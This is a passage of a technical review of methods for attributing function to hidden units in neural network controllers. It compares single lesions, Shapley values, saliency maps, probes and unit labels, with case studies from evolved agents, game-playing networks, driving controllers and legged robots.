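Suppose the output is min(1, A + B), where A and B are the activations of two hidden units, and both activations are 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so lesioning one unit at a time suggests that neither matters, but removing both drops the output to 0.

The opposite error arises if the output is A × B. Removing either unit then removes the whole output:

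| Units left intact | min(1, A + B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single-lesion effects | 0 | 2 |

The intact output is 1 in both cases, but the single-lesion effects add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other.

Feedback through the environment can make units redundant even if the network simply adds their contributions. In the 80-degree turn, either unit can finish the turn alone, so rerunning the simulation without one of them doesn't change the final angle. Rerunning it without both leaves the rover facing its original direction.

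### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the outcome of a group effort among its members. For a network, the calculation starts with every unit lesioned and restores the units one at a time, crediting each with the change in the outcome when it is restored. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of restoration.

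For min(1, A + B), the unit restored first gets credit for the whole output and the other gets none, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. An unconnected third unit would get 0 in every order, so Shapley values distinguish redundant units from idle ones. For A × B, the unit restored last gets all the credit, and the average is again 0.5 each.

In general, let v(S) be the outcome when the units in a set S are intact and all the others are lesioned. If there are n units and S contains |S| of them, the value of unit i is

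φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The factorial factor is the fraction of orders in which the units of S return before i and all other units return after i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the intact outcome minus the outcome with every unit lesioned.
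- Symmetry: two units that always change the outcome by the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Efficiency prevents the double counting described earlier, in which a sensor and the interneuron that relays its signal were each credited with a motor neuron's entire potential of 2.5. Removing either would bring the potential to zero, so their Shapley values are 1.25 each. But efficiency also makes the values depend on how the analyst divides the circuit. In a chain of five relays, each would get 0.5, even though all five are essential.

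Writing the outcome as a formula can be more informative than listing Shapley values, because the formula shows which units work together. If A and B are 1 when intact and 0 when lesioned, min(1, A + B) equals A + B − AB. The last term represents the redundancy, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving each unit 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) compute a formula of this kind over all combinations of elements and then keep only its largest terms.

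### How many lesions it takes

With n units, there are 2ⁿ combinations of intact and lesioned units. The parking circuit has nine sensory neurons and interneurons, which makes 512 combinations. Its simulation had no randomness, so one run per combination is enough, and an ordinary computer could produce the complete table. Publishing all 512 outcomes lets readers check the effect of any single or multiple lesion.

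The number of runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each additional unit, so larger networks require sampling. The analyst draws random orders, restores the units one at a time in each order, and averages the change that each unit produces. If a unit's contribution is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the rest, its average over 1,000 random orders has a standard error of about 0.016. That error doesn't depend directly on the size of the network, although each order takes more runs in a larger one.

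### Evolved agents

Researchers developed these methods largely on simulated creatures whose networks had evolved. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, argued that such agents could help neuroscientists develop new tools of analysis. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, describe one such tool, functional contribution analysis. It assigns each neuron a contribution c and predicts performance after any set of lesions:

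predicted performance = f(sum of c over the intact neurons)

The function f can be any smooth function that never decreases. *Who Does What?*, by Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, describes an earlier version of the method, which alternates between fitting f with the contributions fixed and adjusting the contributions with f fixed, until the prediction error stops falling. For the redundant pair, contributions of 0.5 each fit well if f rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat, with the flat part representing the redundancy.

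The team first tested the method on a ten-neuron network they had built to be hard to analyse. They fitted it to 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations. On a test set of 230 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three redundant neurons, and correlating activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron with no significant effect.

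They then analysed three agents that had evolved to forage and navigate using fully recurrent networks. The correlations between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.992 to 0.9999. In all three, a command neuron that switched the agent between modes of behaviour had a high contribution. They lesioned the motor neurons by cutting only their signals to the rest of the network. These signals contributed almost nothing in the agent with a position sensor, but they mattered in the two agents whose memory depended on feedback from the motor neurons. Disabling the motor neurons completely would not have separated this role from their role in moving the agent.

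The 2003 study reports that its predictions for multiple lesions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. However, some circuits don't fit the formula. Suppose a command can reach the motor neuron through A then B, or through C then D. The output survives if A and B are intact, or C and D, but not if only A and C are, or only B and D. No set of contributions can reproduce this pattern, because the contributions of the two working pairs add up to the same total as those of the two failing pairs. Shapley values can still be calculated for this circuit, and they give each unit a quarter of the output.

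Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates Shapley values from the results of multiple lesions. They demonstrated it on a model of a biological circuit, which Kaufman and colleagues identify as the lamprey's swimming controller, and on data from experiments that reversibly switched off parts of cats' brains. The original version needed a measured or estimated outcome for every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presents faster variants and applies them to foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

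When the experiments are costly, an analyst can train a model to predict the missing outcomes. Kaufman and colleagues did this for eight pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*, using published results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Their model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical that attracted the worm. The ASE pair contributed most for every chemical they analysed, in line with the original study. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average worms found the chemical more successfully without it. These values depend partly on the model's predictions, but prediction errors tend to cancel out if the model has no systematic bias. The parking circuit doesn't need such a model because an analyst can run every combination.

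### A small network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) give the clearest comparison of single and multiple lesions. They evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve neurons received a compressed version of the screen, six chose the action, and only one was hidden. The network scored 337 on average, compared with about 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a human player.

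To lesion a neuron, they cut all its connections. They first lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, running 512 trials of 16 games each for every lesion. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required testing around 70,000 different combinations of lesions in 16 games each.

Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing neuron 0 completely, along with all eleven of its connections, had little effect. In the Shapley analysis, neuron 0 was the most important neuron. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value, although cutting that connection alone made little difference.

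The explanation is that neuron 0 stands for "no action". Its input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself keeps it suppressed. Without this self-inhibition, neuron 0 wins too often and the player stops acting. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, and the player recovers. A simplified version, in which normal play scores 1 and inactivity scores 0, shows the pattern:

| Self-inhibition | Input from neuron −4 | Score |
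|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Single lesions give the self-inhibition an effect of 1 and the input an effect of 0. Their Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5, because the input causes the problem that the self-inhibition corrects. Lesioning the input after the self-inhibition therefore undoes the damage, and biologists call this kind of recovery a paradoxical lesion effect.

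Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons. Lesions that changed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the change in correlations had no such relation to the Shapley values. Two measures taken from the same single lesions can therefore agree, and seem to confirm the single-lesion ranking, without identifying the units that matter in combination.

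They conclude that single lesions give biased results and are better for testing a specific hypothesis than for mapping a network. But whether the result is biased depends on the question. If an engineer wants to know whether this network would play worse without neuron 0, the single lesion correctly shows that it wouldn't. The Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over networks missing anywhere from none to all of the other neurons, and the otherwise intact network counts for only 1/19 of that average. It is therefore a better guide to how neurons interact than to the effect of removing one.

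### Shuffling signals between a thousand robots

*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to policies that let legged robots imitate people and dogs. Each policy has two encoders, groups of units that summarise the recent motion of the person or dog. One uses wavelets to pick out rhythms at different time scales, and the other is a general-purpose network for less regular movement. The rest of the policy controls the robot's joints using both summaries, the current target pose and the robot's own sensor readings.

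To lesion an encoder, the team ran 1,000 simulated robots in parallel and shuffled that encoder's output among them at every control step. Each robot then received a summary of some other robot's target motion. They tested the policy with neither encoder shuffled, with each one shuffled, and with both shuffled, which gives the four outcomes that Shapley values for two encoders require. The average joint errors, in radians, were:

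| Robot | Neither shuffled | General encoder shuffled | Wavelet encoder shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.2035 | 0.2225 | 0.2036 | 0.2224 |
| Four-legged | 0.1047 | 0.1087 | 0.1466 | 0.1526 |

For the four-legged robot, the wavelet encoder's Shapley value is the average of 0.1047 − 0.1466 and 0.1087 − 0.1526, or −0.0429. A negative value means the encoder reduces the error. The general encoder's value is only −0.0050. The pattern is reversed for the humanoid, where the general encoder's value is −0.0189 and the wavelet encoder's is zero.

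Single lesions would have led to the same conclusion here, because the encoders hardly interact on this measure. But on the four-legged robot, lesioning the policy trained with both encoders showed that it relied more on the wavelet encoder, even though the general encoder did better when policies were trained with one encoder each. The attribution therefore describes this trained policy, and an engineer couldn't have predicted it from how well each encoder performed alone.

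Shuffling keeps each encoder's output realistic because every robot receives a complete set of values that the encoder produced. Setting the values to zero, or shuffling each unit separately, could create combinations that the encoder never produces. The encoders read only the target motion, so their outputs stay normal even when the robots stumble. But the activity of an interneuron such as AVA depends on the rover's own movement, so if an experimenter shuffled it among lesioned rovers, the borrowed values might soon become abnormal too. Recordings from intact runs would be safer.

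Realistic values can still form unrealistic combinations. A robot might receive a summary of a trot together with a target pose from a turn, although in normal operation both describe the same motion. If the pairing of robots changes at every step, the summary also jumps between unrelated motions 50 times a second. Keeping the same pairing throughout a run would prevent this, and comparing the two versions would show how much of the damage the jumps cause.

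Shapley values also depend on the outcome chosen. Shuffling made the four-legged robot follow its targets less accurately but fall less often. It completed 89.5% of episodes without a failure with both encoders intact and 99.5% with both shuffled. Heyrman and colleagues don't explain this, but a robot that no longer follows a demanding motion closely may make fewer risky movements. The encoders therefore have favourable Shapley values for accuracy but unfavourable ones for staying upright.

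### Unfamiliar states

The unfamiliar states that lesions create are a bigger problem for Shapley values than for single lesions, because on average half of the other units are still lesioned when a unit is restored. If a walking robot falls over with nearly all of these combinations of lesions, the values depend on the few in which it can still stand.

An experimenter can partly check for this by measuring how far the hidden state after a lesion is from the nearest state recorded in normal runs. Repeating the analysis with different replacements also helps. If AVA's value is large and positive whether the lesion uses its resting potential, its average or its activity from another run, the choice of replacement probably isn't responsible for the result.

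An experimenter could also lesion a unit partially, for example by moving its activity a tenth of the way towards the replacement value, or by adding a little noise, which Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest as an alternative to silencing a neuron. This keeps the network closer to its normal states. But as the change gets smaller, the result approaches the unit's sensitivity and is less informative about what would happen without the unit.

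### Compensation by other units

Other units may compensate for a lesion, as B did in the 80-degree turn. The result should include this compensation if the question is whether the rover would have turned without A. Compensation is sometimes raised as an objection to lesion experiments, but it causes an error only when someone concludes that A did nothing in the intact run. The replay shows that A supplied half of each command, even though the rover still turned without it in the rerun.

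Shapley values can reconcile the two results. In the replay, each unit contributes 40 degrees to the total turn in either order. In the rerun, whichever unit returns first provides all 80 degrees and the other adds nothing, so each unit again averages 40 degrees over the two orders. The values match exactly because the example is symmetric. A real unit's value will often differ between a replay and a rerun.

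The trained weights stay fixed in these experiments, so the network can't learn to work around a lesion. Any compensation comes from its existing connections or from changes in what it observes. Retraining the policy after removing a unit would instead test whether training can find another solution.

### Values for each phase

Like any score for a whole run, a Shapley value can hide contributions that cancel out between phases. If the outcome is the total degrees the rover turns to the right, the analyst can calculate a separate value for each phase, or even each moment, and by additivity these values sum to the value for the run. Additivity doesn't help with an outcome that isn't a sum over phases, such as the rover's final distance from its parking space.

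Even with separate outcomes, if a lesion lasts the whole run, a unit's value for the right turn might reflect either its activity during the turn or its earlier effect on where the rover was when the turn began. Restarting from a state saved at the start of the turn removes the earlier effect. Testing all 512 combinations in each of the rover's five moving phases would take 2,560 short simulations.

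To measure the earlier effects as well, the analyst can treat each neuron in each phase as a separate unit, so that AVA has one Shapley value for the left turn and another for the right turn. Nine neurons in five phases give 45 units and about 35 trillion combinations of them. Sampling 1,000 random orders would take about 44,000 runs, roughly twice the number of search iterations the rover's designers allowed for training one circuit.

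## How saliency maps, probes and unit labels differ from unit attribution

Saliency maps, probes and unit labels are much cheaper than a full Shapley analysis, and people often use them to explain what a controller's hidden units do. But they answer different questions from unit attribution:

- A saliency map scores each input by how strongly the action depends on it at one moment.
- A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the rover's heading, from hidden activity.
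- A unit label describes what a unit responds to, for example "active in right turns".

The toy network, in which units A, B and C copy one sensor and the output is 2A − C, shows the difference. Raising the sensor reading s by 1 raises all three units by 1 and the output y by 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the sensor's saliency is 1. When every route from the input to the output passes once through a set of hidden units h_i, the saliency is

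∂y/∂s = sum over units i of (∂y/∂h_i)(∂h_i/∂s)

Saliency gives only the sum of the terms, but unit attribution needs each term separately. If the output were A − C, the terms would be +1 and −1, so the saliency would be zero even though silencing either unit would change the output.

A probe can recover the sensor reading perfectly from B alone, because B always equals it. The probe can also predict the output perfectly, because the output, 2A − C, equals the reading too. But B isn't connected to the output, so the probe's success shows that B carries the information, not that the network uses it.

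A probe given all three units still can't identify the network's own weights of 2, 0 and −1, because many sets of weights predict the output perfectly. A probe trained to keep its weights small gives each unit a weight of 1/3. Labels don't distinguish the units either, since all three respond to the sensor in the same way.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2020) applies saliency maps, unit labels and an analysis of joint activity to a single controller that keeps a car in its lane. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in images, first reduces each camera image to 32 features. Nineteen neurons with 253 synapses then turn these features into a steering command. Twelve are interneurons, six are command neurons and one is the motor neuron. The neurons are of the same general kind as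 the rover's, but this network learned from recordings of human driving.

Hasani's thesis includes an earlier version of the study, with a detailed explanation of the analyses. The team compared the network with two 64-unit recurrent networks, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), and with a larger convolutional network that had no memory. Each network steered a real car counterclockwise around a test track at about 16 kilometres per hour. On some laps, the team added random noise to the camera images.

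To make the saliency maps, the team used a method called VisualBackProp:

1. Average the activity of each convolutional layer over its channels, which gives one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest layer's map to the size of the map before it, and multiply the two point by point.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

A saliency map gives a region of the image a high score if all the convolutional layers are active there. The calculation uses only these layers, which come before the 19 neurons, so cutting all 253 synapses or reversing the steering command would not change the map of a given image. The 19 neurons influenced the maps only indirectly, because the team trained them together with the convolutional layers. The maps therefore can't show what any of the 19 neurons does, and they are only indirect evidence of what the steering depends on.

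Hasani reports that the 19-neuron network's saliency maps highlighted the road's horizon. The convolutional network's maps highlighted the sides of the road, the LSTM's mostly did too but varied with the lighting, and the CT-RNN's were inconsistent. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), he describes the 19-neuron network as focusing on the kerbside and the horizon, and calls this highly desirable. But the kerb is at the side of the road, which the convolutional network's and LSTM's maps also highlighted. To compare the networks fairly, the team would have needed to decide in advance which parts of the image a good driver should use.

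### Measuring whether the maps are stable

To test the maps under noise, the team compared the map of each noisy image with the map of the same image without noise, over 200 frames. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. For two maps with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance c, their version simplifies to

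SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(s₁² + s₂² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

The noise had a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A variance of 0.3 gives a standard deviation of about 0.55, more than half the pixel range. The 19-neuron network's maps stayed the most similar, and that network was also the least likely to leave the road.

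This is useful evidence about robustness, but a stable map can still be wrong. A method that produced the same grey rectangle for every image would score a perfect 1. The index can also fall when the pattern hasn't changed. If noise halved every value in a map with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, the score would be about 0.64, although the same regions would still stand out. The index only compares the maps with each other, so it can't test Hasani's view that they show the "learned causal structure" of the task.

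### One component that explains 92% of the activity

The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in a network's activity. They left the steering output out of the analysis. The first component accounted for these shares of the variance:

| Network | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| 19-neuron network | 92% |
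| Convolutional network | 83% |
| CT-RNN | 60% |
| LSTM | 51% |

Only the 19-neuron network had a first component that took different values on curves and on straight road. The second component mostly followed finer adjustments. This suggests that the network's activity has a simple relationship to the driving situation.

The 92% is a share of the variance in neural activity, although Hasani describes it as a share of the "driving profile". A high share means the neurons' activity varies mostly along a single direction, which makes it harder to separate their contributions using a recording. In the toy network, the first component accounts for 100% of the variance, and the recording can't separate the units at all.

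### Drawing each neuron's activity on the road

For the third analysis, the team coloured a map of the track according to each neuron's activity at each point. Hasani describes several of the results:

| Neuron | When it was active |
|---|---|
| Interneuron 1 | left turns |
| Interneuron 2 | right turns |
| Command neuron 1 | straight road, and off in left turns |
| Command neuron 2 | generally low, with small changes on straight road |

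The team made a second set of maps showing how quickly each neuron reacts, which they call coupling sensitivity. For example, interneuron 1 reacted faster in left turns. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* also plots individual neurons' activity against the steering output, much like the plots used in the slope method.

These descriptions are unit labels. They make the network easier to discuss and suggest which neurons to test. But a few laps of one track can't fully establish even what a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active in right turns might respond to the turn, or to the lighting and scenery at those bends. Driving the track in the other direction, or feeding the network mirrored images, would help distinguish these explanations.

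### Is the role of every cell known?

Hasani told AIhub that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". This claim is reasonable if "role" means when each neuron is active, since the team published activity maps for all the neurons. But these maps aren't enough to identify a neuron's role in the sense of how it affects the steering.

Command neuron 1 is active on straight road and off in left turns. This activity map fits three possible effects on steering. The neuron might push the steering to the right, with other neurons balancing it on straight road. It might excite a neuron that pushes left, with something else pushing left in left turns. Or it might have almost no effect. Hasani's account of the driving experiments doesn't report silencing any of the 19 neurons or calculating their shares of a steering command.

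The claim is more convincing as a statement about what is possible. The network has only 18 neurons besides the motor neuron, and their equations are known. An analyst could calculate each neuron's contribution to a steering command, or silence each neuron in turn while replaying recorded video. This would be much harder to do thoroughly for a network with thousands of units.

### Does the network capture the task's causal structure?

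MIT CSAIL's 2021 account *These neural networks know what they're doing* describes a later study with a stronger claim, that networks of this kind can learn the true cause-and-effect structure of a navigation task. It quotes Hasani calling the earlier finding about attention "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it". The SSIM scores had measured only whether the maps were stable.

The researchers tested the networks on simulated drones with a single camera. The drones flew to a target, chased a moving one or followed a series of markers. The settings included a forest and a neighbourhood, in clear weather, rain and fog. These networks did as well as others on simple tasks in good weather and better on harder ones, such as chasing an object through a rainstorm. Hasani adds that only these networks focused on the object of interest in every environment.

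Good performance in new weather is evidence that a policy relies on the target more than on the background. A policy that had learned to follow the colour of the sky, for example, should fail in fog. But a policy might also cope with rain because its image processing is less sensitive to noise. A more direct test would move the target and change the background one at a time.

Even if the claim is true, it is about how the policy relates to its environment. A drone could respond to the right object while some of its units did nothing and others pushed its output away from the correct turn. We can therefore know that a policy has learned the causes that matter in its task without knowing which of its units cause its actions.

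### Testing explanations based on saliency maps

Unlike the driving study's maps, many saliency methods do measure an effect on the output, but people can still easily read too much into them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers about game-playing agents. All 46 treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experiments.

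They then tested explanations of this kind on agents trained to play two Atari games, using three types of map. The first type uses gradients, the second blurs small regions of the screen, and the third hides whole objects. Blurring can produce images that the game would never show, so for the tests the researchers changed the state of the game and let it draw the screen normally.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular explanation that agents play well because they learn to aim at a tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it. But it weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore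 the original pattern.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score, often as strongly as the player's character. The researchers reset the score from time to time, changed it at random, fixed it, and made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

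The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, a surprising and useful finding. But it couldn't show how the agent used the score, or how badly the agent would play if the score were wrong.

The last test checked whether enemies become more salient as they approach. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies instead, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. One enemy had a weak but statistically clear correlation of −0.28 in the recording, which shrank to −0.03 when the researchers moved it.

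Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but don't explain it by themselves. Their experiments cast more doubt on the explanations people gave than on the maps. A map that highlights a tunnel on the right but not on the left may accurately depict an agent that never learned a general idea of a tunnel. The agents had no memory, and the researchers warn that repeated interventions would be harder to interpret in recurrent agents, which can remember earlier ones.

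Gradient maps and blurring maps can also differ for the same policy. Xing, Nagata, Zou and colleagues (2023) train a policy so that its gradient map resembles the map produced by perturbing its input. They aim for a map that takes little compute and is easy to interpret. However, the extra training changes the policy, so the improved map describes the new policy and may not describe the original.

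### Ranking the senses of a four-legged robot

Saliency has worked better as a way to choose sensors. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Its policies received 64 feedback values of nine types. The team used integrated gradients to score each value's effect on each action at every time step, added the sizes of those effects across all the actions, and averaged the results for each type.

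Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total importance. Their ranking changed during a movement. When the robot was getting up, the direction of gravity mattered most while it rolled over, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing. In trotting and bounding, joint positions and linear velocity alternated as the most important within each stride.

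The team then trained new policies using only the most important types for each skill. These averaged 94% to 99% of the original policies' performance. Policies trained on the five less important types reached only 12% of the original forward speed when trotting and 6% when bounding. For getting up, one such policy performed about as well as the original, but training succeeded much less often.

This is good evidence that the ranking helps engineers choose sensors. It is weaker evidence about what the original policies used, because a retrained policy can find a different solution. The policies with fewer inputs also started training from specially chosen poses, while the original policies started from random ones, so the inputs weren't the only difference.

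The scores have some limits of their own:

- They use absolute values, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered a joint command.
- The baseline sets every input to zero. But the gravity vector always has a length of 1, so the baseline is a state that the robot can't be in. It may also favour inputs that are usually far from zero.
- Several inputs carry the same information. For example, foot positions can be calculated from joint positions, so a low score for foot positions doesn't make them uninformative.

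Trotting and bounding policies also receive a clock signal that marks the position in the stride. Yu and colleagues left it out of the main ranking, but it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of feedback. They suggest that its correlation with foot contact may partly explain why foot contact scored low. The scores don't show which hidden units combine these signals.

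### Making labels systematic

In the driving study, researchers labelled neurons by looking at coloured maps. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) labels units more systematically with decision trees, which predict a unit's response from the robot's state through a series of simple questions. For the rover, one branch might be "the heading is above 20 degrees and the x position is below 1 metre, so the unit is highly active". The conditions along the branch serve as a label.

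Wang and colleagues use the trees to find factors of variation, the separate ways in which situations differ, and then score how disentangled the network is. In a fully disentangled network, different units represent different factors. One common score is the mutual information gap. The information that a unit carries about a factor is

I = H(factor) − H(factor | unit)

where H is entropy, as in transfer entropy. The gap for a factor is

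(highest I − second-highest I) / H(factor)

with the two values coming from the two most informative units.

Suppose a rover is equally likely to be left or right of its parking space and, independently, equally likely to be moving or stopped. One unit is on when the rover is on the left, and another is on when it is moving. Each unit carries one bit of information about its own factor and none about the other, so both gaps are 1, the best possible score. The scores would still be 1 if neither unit were connected to the motors but the rover behaved the same way. In the toy network, the gap is 0 because all three units carry the same information, although their contributions are completely different.

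If a tree uses only the current state, its label also leaves out the memory that makes a recurrent unit useful. The unit may respond differently in two identical states because the robot arrived by different routes, and the tree has to average these responses. Adding earlier observations to the tree's inputs would help, but would make the labels longer.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) label the units of control policies with compositional concepts, which combine simple conditions using words such as "and", "or" and "not". A natural score for a match is the number of steps at which the unit is active and the concept is true, divided by the number at which at least one holds. If a unit is active for 80 steps, a concept is true for 100, and they overlap for 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. An analyst can then search for the combination of conditions with the highest score.

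More complex concepts usually fit better because there are more of them to try, so it makes sense to check each label on new runs. Even a label that holds on every run describes what activates the unit, not what the unit does to the motors.

### Probes that researchers test with interventions

Researchers label a unit by finding the situations that activate it, whereas with a probe they first choose a quantity and then look for it in the hidden activity. A probe is helpful when the quantity is spread over many units and no single unit has a clear label.

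A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with baselines. If a probe can predict the rover's next turn from the raw sensor readings, predicting it from hidden activity shows little about what the network computes. Two useful baselines are a probe trained on the sensor readings and one trained on the hidden activity of an untrained network.

To find out whether the policy uses the information, researchers can change the hidden activity in the direction the probe has found. If w is the list of the probe's weights, they replace the hidden state h with

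h + αw

and choose α to set the size of the change. If the action changes as expected, the direction affects behaviour.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. They studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. For each square, they trained probes to predict from the network's hidden activity how the agent would later move onto that square and in which direction it would push a box off it. When they added the probes' direction vectors to the hidden activity, they could make the agent follow a different route. This is much stronger evidence of a plan than accurate probes alone, because the agent acted on the altered plan.

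The result still doesn't show how much each unit contributed. In the toy network, the probe with weights of 1/3 passes the same test. Setting α to 3 raises all three units by 1, and the output rises by 1, as the probe predicts. An intervention on a direction tests the units as a group, so it can't show that their separate effects differ.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied the units of a similar Sokoban network more closely. They found channels of the hidden state that store planned moves, each for one direction. They also examined the weights between these channels and described how the weights extend a plan from one square to the next. Their analysis is closer to unit attribution than a probe is, because it describes each channel's effect on other channels as well as labeling it.

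The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Object scored | Time scale | Intervention? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | each input | one moment, sometimes averaged over a run | only on inputs, in some versions | treating a highlighted region as an explanation of behaviour |
| Principal components | combinations of units | a whole recording | no | treating variation in activity as influence on the output |
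| Probe | information in a group of units | one moment, after training on many | only if researchers add one | assuming that the policy uses whatever the probe can read |
| Unit label | what activates a unit | many moments or runs | usually none | assuming that a unit active in a turn causes the turn |
| Unit attribution | a unit's effect on the output | a step, phase or run | in lesion and Shapley methods | applying a score outside the phase, reference value or lesion it was measured with |

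## Checking attributions against interventions, from small networks to robot policies

Few studies make a prediction about each hidden unit and then remove the units to test the prediction. Studies that run all or part of such a test cover forecasting networks with a few dozen units, a games-console processor, simulated animals, and robot policies with billions of parameters.

### Testing memory cells one at a time

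Engineers often study an unfamiliar device by feeding it a simple signal and measuring the response. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, did this with the cells of trained LSTMs:

1. Take one cell out of the trained network, along with its own input and recurrent weights.
2. Feed it a step, an input that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through. Record how far its output changes and how long it takes to settle near its final value.
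3. Feed it a sine wave. Record the amplitude and frequency of its output, and its correlation with the input.
4. Rank all the network's cells by each measure.
5. Remove cells from the full network one at a time, and compare the damage with the ranking.

They expected the most important cells to be those with a large sine amplitude or a large step response in either direction. They tested this on four networks of 128 cells. Two classified handwritten digits and protein structures, and the other two forecast share prices and carbon dioxide levels.

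| Task | Spread of step responses | Spread of sine amplitudes | Effect of removing one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.58 | 0.30 | much larger for cells with strong responses |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.12 | 0.04 | larger for cells with strong responses |
| Share prices | 0.16 | 0.05 | larger mainly for cells at the ends of the ranking |
| Proteins | 0.54 | 0.22 | about the same for every cell |

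The digit and carbon dioxide results support the prediction. The team also counts the protein result as a success, because they judged that the cells in that network responded similarly. But the cells' step responses varied almost as much as in the digit network, where removing different cells had very different effects. By that measure, the prediction failed for proteins. The team compared the ranking with smoothed curves of the damage. A rank correlation for each task would have made the test easier to judge.

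Isolating a cell also removes its recurrent partners. In a working LSTM, a cell's gates depend on the previous outputs of all the cells in its layer, but an isolated cell gets feedback only from itself. A linear example shows how much this can matter. Let u receive the input x and exchange signals with a partner v:

u(t+1) = 0.5 u(t) + 0.4 v(t) + x(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5 v(t) + 0.4 u(t)

If the input jumps from 0 to 1, u responds as follows:

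| Test | Final response of u | Steps to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 2 | 4 |
| u with v | 5.6 | 21 |

The isolated test would classify u as fast and fairly weak, although in the network it is slow and strong.

The test also leaves out everything after the cell, so it doesn't show whether the cell raises or lowers the network's output. Hasani and colleagues call a cell excitatory if its output rises with its own input and inhibitory if its output falls. In the toy network, where the output is 2A − C and B is unconnected, all three units would have the same step response and count as excitatory.

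When the team trained larger networks, the average sine amplitude fell roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Removing one cell may therefore reveal less as networks grow.

### A Shapley value for every time step

A Shapley value is normally one number for a whole run. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, turned it into a time series and compared it with each unit's recorded activity. Their study is the most direct test of whether a unit's activity indicates its contribution.

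The calculation restores lesioned units in random orders, as in the arcade-game study, but the outcome is the network's whole output trace instead of its score. Let y(t; S) be the output at step t when only the units in S are intact. Then

contribution of i at step t = average over orders of [y(t; S with i) − y(t; S)]

where S contains the units restored before i. Each unit gets a curve as long as the run, and at every step the curves add up to the intact output minus the output with all units removed.

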